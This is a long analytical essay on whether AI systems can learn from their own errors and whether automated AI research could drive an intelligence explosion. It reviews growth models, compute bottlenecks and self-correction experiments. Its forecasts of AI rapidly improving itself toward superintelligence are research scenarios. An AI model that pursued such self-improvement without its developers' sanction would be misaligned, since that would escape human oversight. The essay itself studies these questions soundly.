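Fatigue is a simpler case because a machine doesn't tire. It can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a clerk who works about 40, and its judgement doesn't get worse at night.

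Lifespan limits how much a person can learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. A machine doesn't have this limit, because its developers can keep its weights and all the data it gathered even if they retire it after a year.

The same figure also shows the machine's worst disadvantage, which is that it uses far more data than a person does. Developers train large language models on several trillion words. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, one trillion words of English contain $5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, about 160 times the human lifetime maximum. Games show a similar gap. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games of Go against itself, whereas a professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

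This comparison is a little unfair to the machine, because a network starts from random numbers, while a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped. Zheng and Meister put this inheritance at no more than about 0.8 gigabytes, even if every letter of the genome affected the brain. That isn't much data, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it. A child's eyes also take in vastly more than 10 bits a second, and some of this might train the brain without the child noticing. Zheng and Meister doubt that it adds up to much. Their main example is kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. But stripes are very simple to learn compared with everything a child picks up by looking.

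Needing many examples matters little when they are easy to produce. A Go program can produce more by playing another game. But a central banker may see two or three financial crises in a career, and a machine that needs thousands would learn less from them than the banker does.

### Pooling the experience of many copies

People pass on skills largely by talking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study of 17 languages in which speech carried about 39 bits a second in each. A network of 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at that rate would take 1,300 years, while a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in under three minutes.

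Sotala lists copying and the transfer of skills among the advantages of digital minds. Present systems can be fully copied, but moving one skill from one network to another takes much more than copying a file. Sotala also lists the ability to redesign one's own mind. Neither people nor released models can do this, though engineers can redesign a model but not a person.

Patel's claim that merged copies could become a superintelligence depends on how much the copies learn in total. If 10,000 copies of the customs assistant each work 40 hours a week, together they gain 400,000 hours of experience every week. That is 200 working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

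But copies share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 10,000 swap the day and the month, the 10,000 rejection notices contain one lesson. Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. If $n$ learners have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

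independent learners. With $n = 10{,}000$ and a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to about 99. Extra copies hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 100. If the correlation were 0.1, the 10,000 copies would be worth ten.

Ninety-nine independent clerks would still gather about two working years of experience a week, or a forty-year career's worth in about five months. The formula also applies only to copies trying to learn the same thing. Copies spread over many jobs lose much less to correlation, because a bookkeeper and a video editor learn different lessons from their errors. Developers can also reduce the correlation by giving copies different cases or instructions.

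Human organisations could also pool their errors, but mostly don't. Fishbach told Chicago Booth that people keep their failures private because they don't realise how much information failures contain, even though others readily learn from them. A company can automatically log every failure of every copy of an AI.

### Feedback that takes six months

Suppose an audit takes six months to find a wrong tariff code that the customs website accepted. Ten thousand copies of an AI can file many forms in that time, but none of them learns anything about tariff codes until the first audits come back. They then try again and wait another six months, so they get two rounds of learning a year, the same as a single human clerk.

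Extra copies of the AI can try 10,000 different approaches in each round, which is a huge advantage if one of them is good. But they can't shorten a sequence in which each lesson depends on the one before. Twelve such lessons at six months each would take six years, even with a million copies.

A learner can sometimes avoid waiting for a result by using an earlier sign of it. The monkeys' brains did this when the dopamine burst came at the light instead of the juice, and a chess program does it by estimating its chance of winning after every move. If something visible within a week predicted the audit well, the copies could have 52 rounds a year instead of two. But they would first need completed audits to learn which signs to trust, and a sign that works for ordinary forms may fail for unusual ones. In Go or mathematics, the machine can compute the result without waiting. Elsewhere the delay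 is part of the task, so greater intelligence doesn't remove it.

### Does civilisation set the limit?

In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that people's surroundings limit their intelligence more than their brains do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language, never read a book, and met few difficult problems. In Chollet's view, most of what we call human intelligence is in tools, books and institutions, so an AI with a superhuman brain, living in our world, would probably do no better than a clever person of today. If brains were the main limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would already achieve far more than they do. Chollet also argued that a single AI couldn't build a better one alone, because building an AI takes a whole civilisation.

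Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion, replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His answer about high IQs is convincing. The mathematician John von Neumann didn't have a brain a hundred times larger than other people's, or one that ran ten thousand times faster, so his life is poor evidence about a machine with such advantages. Similarly, nobody could have predicted moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzees.

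Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero. In three days, the program surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations, without using any of it. This shows that a civilisation's knowledge doesn't limit a program in a game where it can check every result itself, but it doesn't show the same for medicine, where much of the knowledge came from watching what happened to patients. Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it, and that nobody has shown the amount to be thirty years instead of three days. That is logically fair, but the amount is still unknown, and three days is plainly not enough for a task where feedback takes six months.

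He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together on an online forum, led by four masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human minds combine when they can communicate only through language, but it is a single game. The game also counts slightly against pooled copies, since they too would have to combine their judgements, even if they have better ways to do it.

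A narrower version of Chollet's objection still holds, because some knowledge can be gained only by observing or acting in the world, and a machine has to wait for it as people do. This limits how fast a machine can learn, but it doesn't follow that the limit is at human level. Two people in the same city with the same library can differ enormously in what they learn there, and a machine could read the whole library.

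The two also disagree about AI research itself. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might then go 50 times as fast. In the simplest model, where a share $s$ of the work can't be hurried, the speed-up is

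$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{1000}}$$

and a speed-up of 50 requires $s$ to be about 2%. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would keep $s$ low, but he gives no measurement of it. If a fifth of the work couldn't be hurried, the same researchers would go just under five times as fast, and waiting for computers to finish large experiments could easily take up a fifth.

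## Mathematical models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

The speed-up that Yudkowsky imagines happens only once, but premise 4 also depends on what happens next. Faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again, but each discovery also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

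In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work on itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

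The ratio is a good way to state the problem but doesn't help much to solve it, because researchers can measure recalcitrance only from the progress it is supposed to explain. More recent models replace recalcitrance with quantities they can estimate from the history of research.

### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances. Applied to AI, it is

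$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If $A$ doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

This is much like Bostrom's ratio, with effort on top and difficulty underneath.

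The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well research can be shared among more people. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the percentage rate at which a team of fixed size improves $A$ halves each time $A$ quadruples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep growing steadily.

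Now suppose AI does all the research. More efficient algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, so $L = CA$, where $C$ is the computing power that runs them and stays fixed. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

where $k$ is another constant. Each doubling of $A$ doubles the labour, which multiplies the speed of research by $2^{\lambda}$, but it also multiplies the difficulty by $2^{\beta}$. Progress therefore accelerates when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or equivalently when

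$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which $A$ rises when cumulative research effort rises by one per cent. We can estimate it from past growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then $L^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must have grown equally fast, so $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The return to research is easy to confuse with the exponent $p$, especially since Ord uses the letter $r$ for $p$. Both have a threshold of 1, but when $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the return to research is 1.2 and $p$ is 1.1.

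Ord also points out that this models an efficiency or labour explosion, not really an intelligence explosion. The company ends up with a vast number of AI researchers who are no cleverer than before. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $A$ is growing threefold a year when AI takes over the research. The initial growth rate is then $g = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Solving the equation gives the time that $A$ takes to grow $M$-fold:

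$$t = \frac{1 - M^{-(\lambda-\beta)}}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g}$$

When $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, growth is exponential and an $M$-fold gain takes $\ln M / g$. For three values of $\lambda$, the table shows how long the first thousandfold gain takes, how long the second takes, and how long the first would take if automation made research five times faster at the start.

| $\lambda$ | Return to research, $r$ | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain | First thousandfold, with a fivefold speed-up |
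|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 years | 18.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.5 years | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |

With $r = 0.8$, progress keeps slowing down, but with a single initial fivefold speed-up it still reaches the thousandfold gain in 1.8 years. With $r = 1.2$ and no initial speed-up, progress accelerates but takes 4.5 years to get there. If a thousandfold gain is enough to cross the human range, AI could cross it quickly without self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed.

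The return to research, $r$, matters much more for larger gains. The first thousandfold gain takes twice as long with $r = 0.8$ as with $r = 1.2$, and the next thousandfold gain takes eight times as long with the lower value as with the higher. Unless the human range is very wide, whether $r$ exceeds 1 therefore affects how far AI gets beyond human level more than how long it stays at human level.

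With $\lambda = 0.5$, a fivefold speed-up takes 25 times as much labour, though a company that could copy its AI researchers might manage this easily.

### Estimates of the return to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the return to research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI has automated AI research. Davidson then worked out a fuller estimate with a co-author. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with data on computer vision, where the research organisation Epoch found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

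| Step | $r$ after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models, which help research more than extra copies do | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after the main training phase add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to find easy new gains | 1.7 |
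| Ideas get harder to find as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is only just above 1, and the adjustments are much larger than that margin. The first adjustment, for example, doubles the estimate. That factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If more capable models were no more useful than extra copies, the factor would be 1 and the final estimate would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

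Even if $r$ is above 1, the acceleration may be gentle. With the median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before, or about 14% less with $r$ at the top of its range.

### How much progress, and how fast

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research, and that $\lambda$ is 0.6. The faster thinking then multiplies the pace of research by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. The extra researchers multiply it by only $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, because they get in each other's way. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast. A survey that asked five AI researchers for the overall effect implied a figure of about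 ten. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of eight, with a range from two to 32.

Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate how much room for improvement remains. They guess that such an AI would take about $10^{28}$ computing operations to train, while a person learns everything in a lifetime with about $10^{24}$, so matching human learning would be a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. AI could improve beyond that, since people study for only a few hours a day and their brain cells can't copy what other brain cells have learned. They put the total room for improvement at six to 16 factors of ten, or six to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

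They then ran simulations with values drawn from these ranges, keeping computing power fixed. In about 60% of them, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Within four months, the figures were about 40% for three years of progress and 10% for ten. Three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which was the gap between an ordinary accountant and the best one in the earlier illustration.

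Most of the three-year result comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress went eight times as fast for a year, without accelerating further, that year would produce eight years' worth. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so this counts as four years of overall AI progress. Acceleration matters more for the ten-year result.

Acceleration also ends early in their typical case. They assume that $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so an initial value of 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. The limit's location is the least certain number in the model. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a commenter speaking for the study agreed that the range for the limit should be much wider, which would give more weight to dramatic explosions.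 A wider range would also include closer limits, though these matter less if AI only has to cross the range of human ability.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats each improvement as if it helped research immediately. In practice, an AI company has to train a new model before it can put the model to work. Ord therefore rewrote the equation in steps, where $A_n$ is the AI's ability after $n$ trips round the loop:

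$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

For example, with $f(A) = A^2$ and a starting value of 1, ability in the continuous version, $dA/dt = A^2$, becomes infinite at time 1. In the stepped version, with one step per unit of time, ability is 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but with a fixed generation time, ability can't become infinite in finite time however quickly $f$ rises, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

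Ability can become infinite only if the steps get shorter fast enough. Ord cites the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers working to double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the steps last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, and ability never becomes infinite.

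Real generation times probably can't get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and developing a better method for the main phase of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the program code around a model in seconds, but the gains are limited while the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth while automation shortens generation times, then fast exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau. These limits don't make the process safe or slow, since a decade of progress would take a year if research went ten times as fast.

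Since premise 4 doesn't need infinity, what matters more for the argument is how fast a loop with a delay can go. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, answers this with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

$$R = \frac{\text{gain in research productivity from better AI}}{\text{rate at which research gets harder}}$$

A small improvement in AI leads to larger ones if $R$ is above 1 and dies away if $R$ is below 1. In Jones's equation with AI labour, $R$ is $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research. If each cycle of improvement takes a time $\tau$, the improvement can grow at a rate of at most $\ln R/\tau$, however much computing power and labour the company adds. With $R = 2$ and a cycle of six months, the improvement can at most double every six months.

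Burtsev also calculates how long AI might take to get from AGI to superintelligence. He places AGI at 50% of the way to the limit of present methods and superintelligence at 80%. With no help from AI, the transition takes 72 years. With weak help that never pushes $R$ above 1, it takes 53 years. Progressively stronger feedback reduces this to 12 years, 2.7 years, and less than six months. Only the strength of the feedback changes, and the feedback loop takes half a year in each case. Burtsev chose the strengths to show what the model can do, so the range from 53 years to less than six months reflects how little anyone knows about them.

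The 12-year case shows particularly clearly that speed and self-amplification are different. $R$ rises above 1 for a while but falls back well before AI reaches AGI. The interval is still only a sixth of what it would be without feedback, because the earlier burst leaves a lasting lead.

Several companies can also form a feedback loop together that none of them has alone. Suppose two companies each have $R = 0.7$ from their own improvements, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published work and departing staff. In Burtsev's model, their combined $R$ is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass between the companies. Someone measuring only one company could miss this.

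### Is the loop strong enough yet?

A rising trend doesn't settle whether the loop sustains itself. A company that hires more people and buys more computers can speed up its progress even if AI contributes nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to measure the strength of the loop itself. They multiply three quantities, and AI progress accelerates without extra people or computing power if the product exceeds 1:

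$$r \times \frac{\text{rise in research effort}}{\text{ECI point}} \times \frac{\text{ECI points}}{\text{rise in efficiency}} > 1$$

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. Rises in effort and efficiency are in natural logarithms, so a rise of 0.15 is roughly 15%.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. For the last quantity they use 6.5, which comes from comparing the ECI scores of many models with the computing power used to train them. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than

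$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Gaining one ECI point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort when the return is 1. Progress keeps its pace if the extra point makes AI useful enough to supply that effort, and accelerates if AI supplies more.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. By the end, engineers in an Anthropic survey reported that it made them four times as productive. This gives

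$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

This is a useful calculation, but reasonable changes to its inputs can reverse the result.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's own estimates of their productivity, and it concerns engineers' work rather than research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If AI had only doubled total research effort, the estimate would be about 4% per point.

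An average over 16 points can also understate the recent gain per point. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the latest models would add about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples each year, the return is $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. Acceleration would then have already begun if the rough estimate of 9% is right. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold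 a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

A different calculation using figures from Cunningham and colleagues makes acceleration look harder. It estimates the benefit of an ECI point as $\gamma S$, where $S$ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and $\gamma$ measures how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older data give a $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching the threshold would take about half of all research spending if $\gamma$ is 0.3, and even all of it would barely be enough if $\gamma$ is 0.15. But the estimate of $\gamma$ combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, and companies don't publish $S$.

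### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. How much this limits self-improvement depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of experiments with more thought. When it is zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding computing power doesn't speed up progress.

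The difference is enormous. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company gets 900 times as much labour but no more computing power. A standard formula for combining the two gives these results, before any allowance for researchers duplicating each other's work:

| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
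| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2 | 240 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume that $\sigma$ is 1. If it were 0.5, their 900-fold increase in labour would at most double research effort, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not raise it further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ from data on AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so computing power wouldn't hold back self-improvement. Their second version accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. In that version, $\sigma$ is about zero, and AI labour adds little without more computing power. Their data on research computing and wages are limited and don't show which version is right.

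Davidson and Houlden give two reasons to doubt the pessimistic version. First, software has kept improving in recent years even though companies haven't been able to run more full-size experiments, because the largest models have grown along with the supply of computers. Second, AI researchers guessed in interviews that with a tenth of the computing power they would work 40% more slowly. If $\sigma$ were zero and computing power were the bottleneck, they would work 90% more slowly. The researchers haven't experienced such a cut, but they do run these kinds of experiments. Both points suggest that researchers can make progress with smaller tests, as Yudkowsky expected.

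Computing power can also grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better AI earns a company more money, which it spends on chips. Worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year. This loop can help sustain acceleration even if software alone can't, but it depends on factories, power stations and investors, which AI researchers can't speed up much.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. They accept that this would be expensive, and as a cheap substitute they propose asking research managers how much they would gain from having twice as many researchers and how much from having twice as much computing power.

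### Work that only people can do

The growth equation assumes that AI can do every part of research. If people still have to do some of it, they can become the bottleneck, however many copies of the AI there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, from improvements in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do.

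If people must do a fifth of the work and can't be hurried, research can go at most five times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. But suppose that each 1% improvement in AI also shrinks the human share by 0.1%. A thousandfold improvement would then halve that share, to a tenth of the work, and raise the limit to ten times. For a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to take over all but 1% of the work. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones. Those last tasks are likely to include judging which experiments are worth doing, where AI gets the least feedback.

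### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the main phase of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If so, part of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on growth in computing power and would stop if that growth stopped.

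Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let a model's capability be

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 then does nothing, because the model is too small to benefit. An AI company could discover excellent algorithms and have to wait for bigger computers before it could use them.

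They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they knew larger computers were coming. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that work well on the computers they had, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but the past rate of algorithmic progress would then be a poor guide to the new search, because nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for fixed hardware, which cut $r$ from 3 to 1.7, is one rough attempt to allow for this.

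### Narrow and broad acceleration

The growth equation represents AI's ability with a single number, but a real AI might become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at accounting or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help with AI research "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". Self-improvement can continue as long as narrow abilities improve, so AI research could accelerate while broad abilities improve at their old pace.

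They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every field, mainly because new algorithms are easy to verify. A program can measure within minutes whether a new algorithm is faster. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing power, an AI might not match people at work whose results can't be clearly scored. An AI could then pass human level at mathematics and programming within months but stay below it for years at jobs where mistakes take a long time to be discovered.

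Uneven progress can also slow the loop itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, because the other process uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also improves the other process. Some processes have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

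Still, narrow progress could lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and updates its own weights after release, which would provide the continual learning that today's models lack. An AI that had only been good at improving algorithms could then start learning accounting from its mistakes on the job, although it would still have to wait for audits to reveal them.

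## Controlled experiments: do AI models learn from their own errors?

No AI yet learns accounting from its audits, but researchers have spent several years testing simpler kinds of learning from errors. In a typical experiment, they give a model tasks with known answers, let it fail at some, and measure whether it then does better than a similar model that had no chance to learn. The results depend heavily on what reveals the model's errors.

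### Correcting an answer within a task

The simplest test is to ask a model to check its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On 1,319 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% at first and 74.7% after two rounds of review. On common-sense questions, its score fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of the maths problems. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

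Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but random guessing with the same help could explain most of the gain. Each question has five possible answers. If a model guessed up to twice among the other four whenever its first answer was wrong, it would correct half of its errors, which would raise the score to 87.9%.

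Those models are long obsolete. A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers well. Before this training, it also got worse when it revised. Simply training it on examples of successful corrections mostly taught it to leave its answers alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same result, because the model could earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and then changing nothing.

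Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Fixing a wrong answer earns $\alpha$, spoiling a right one costs $\alpha$, and leaving the result unchanged earns nothing. On 500 competition maths problems, the results were:

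| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounted for 14.4 points of that 15.6-point improvement. The result was better in programming, where a model that SCoRe had trained on one set of problems went from 52.4% to 64.6% on another set when it revised, mostly by fixing wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so they couldn't say whether further rounds would help.

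Newer models can often improve their answers by revising them, without any special training. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic, reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. The largest gains came on a logic task where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, which makes a solution hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, the gain from revising correlated at 0.65 with how easy the answers were to check.

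Some of these gains may come from the extra computing rather than from noticing errors, because Stav and colleagues didn't give the unrevised models the same number of tries. In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues compared methods using the same number of answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds solved 83.0% of the maths problems, while a simple majority vote solved 88.2%.

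A stronger model may also have more trouble fixing its remaining errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones do, because stronger models make deeper errors. If this holds generally, a model that relies only on checking itself will gain less and less as it improves, which is a problem for premise 2.

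Running a test is a more reliable check than rereading an answer. Daily Dose of DS, an online course, reports that Cursor's coding model began to write and run tests of its own programs during reinforcement learning. A crash is real evidence of a mistake. However, an agent that misunderstands the task may write a test that repeats the misunderstanding. For example, if the customs assistant reads the month first, its test will approve the wrong date.

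### How a model learns from a failed attempt in training

To make a correction outlast the session, developers mainly use reinforcement learning with a verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed account of one version:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem.
2. The verifier marks each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
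3. The training program compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The score for attempt $i$, with mark $r_i$, is

$$s_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's marks. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each success scores $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure scores $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one attempt succeeds, it scores +2.65, so rarer successes have more influence.

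If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. A failure is therefore useful only if another attempt at the same problem succeeded. Very hard problems are almost worthless for training, because if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. The method is also crude because it gives every step in a failed solution the same score of −0.58, including the correct steps.

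The method still works well. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero from a network that had already learned from text, without giving it worked solutions to study. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. It also began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had taught it to. Training had produced some of the self-correction that earlier models lacked.

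R1-Zero needed 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. A student who attempted 50 problems a day would take about 290 years to do as many.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

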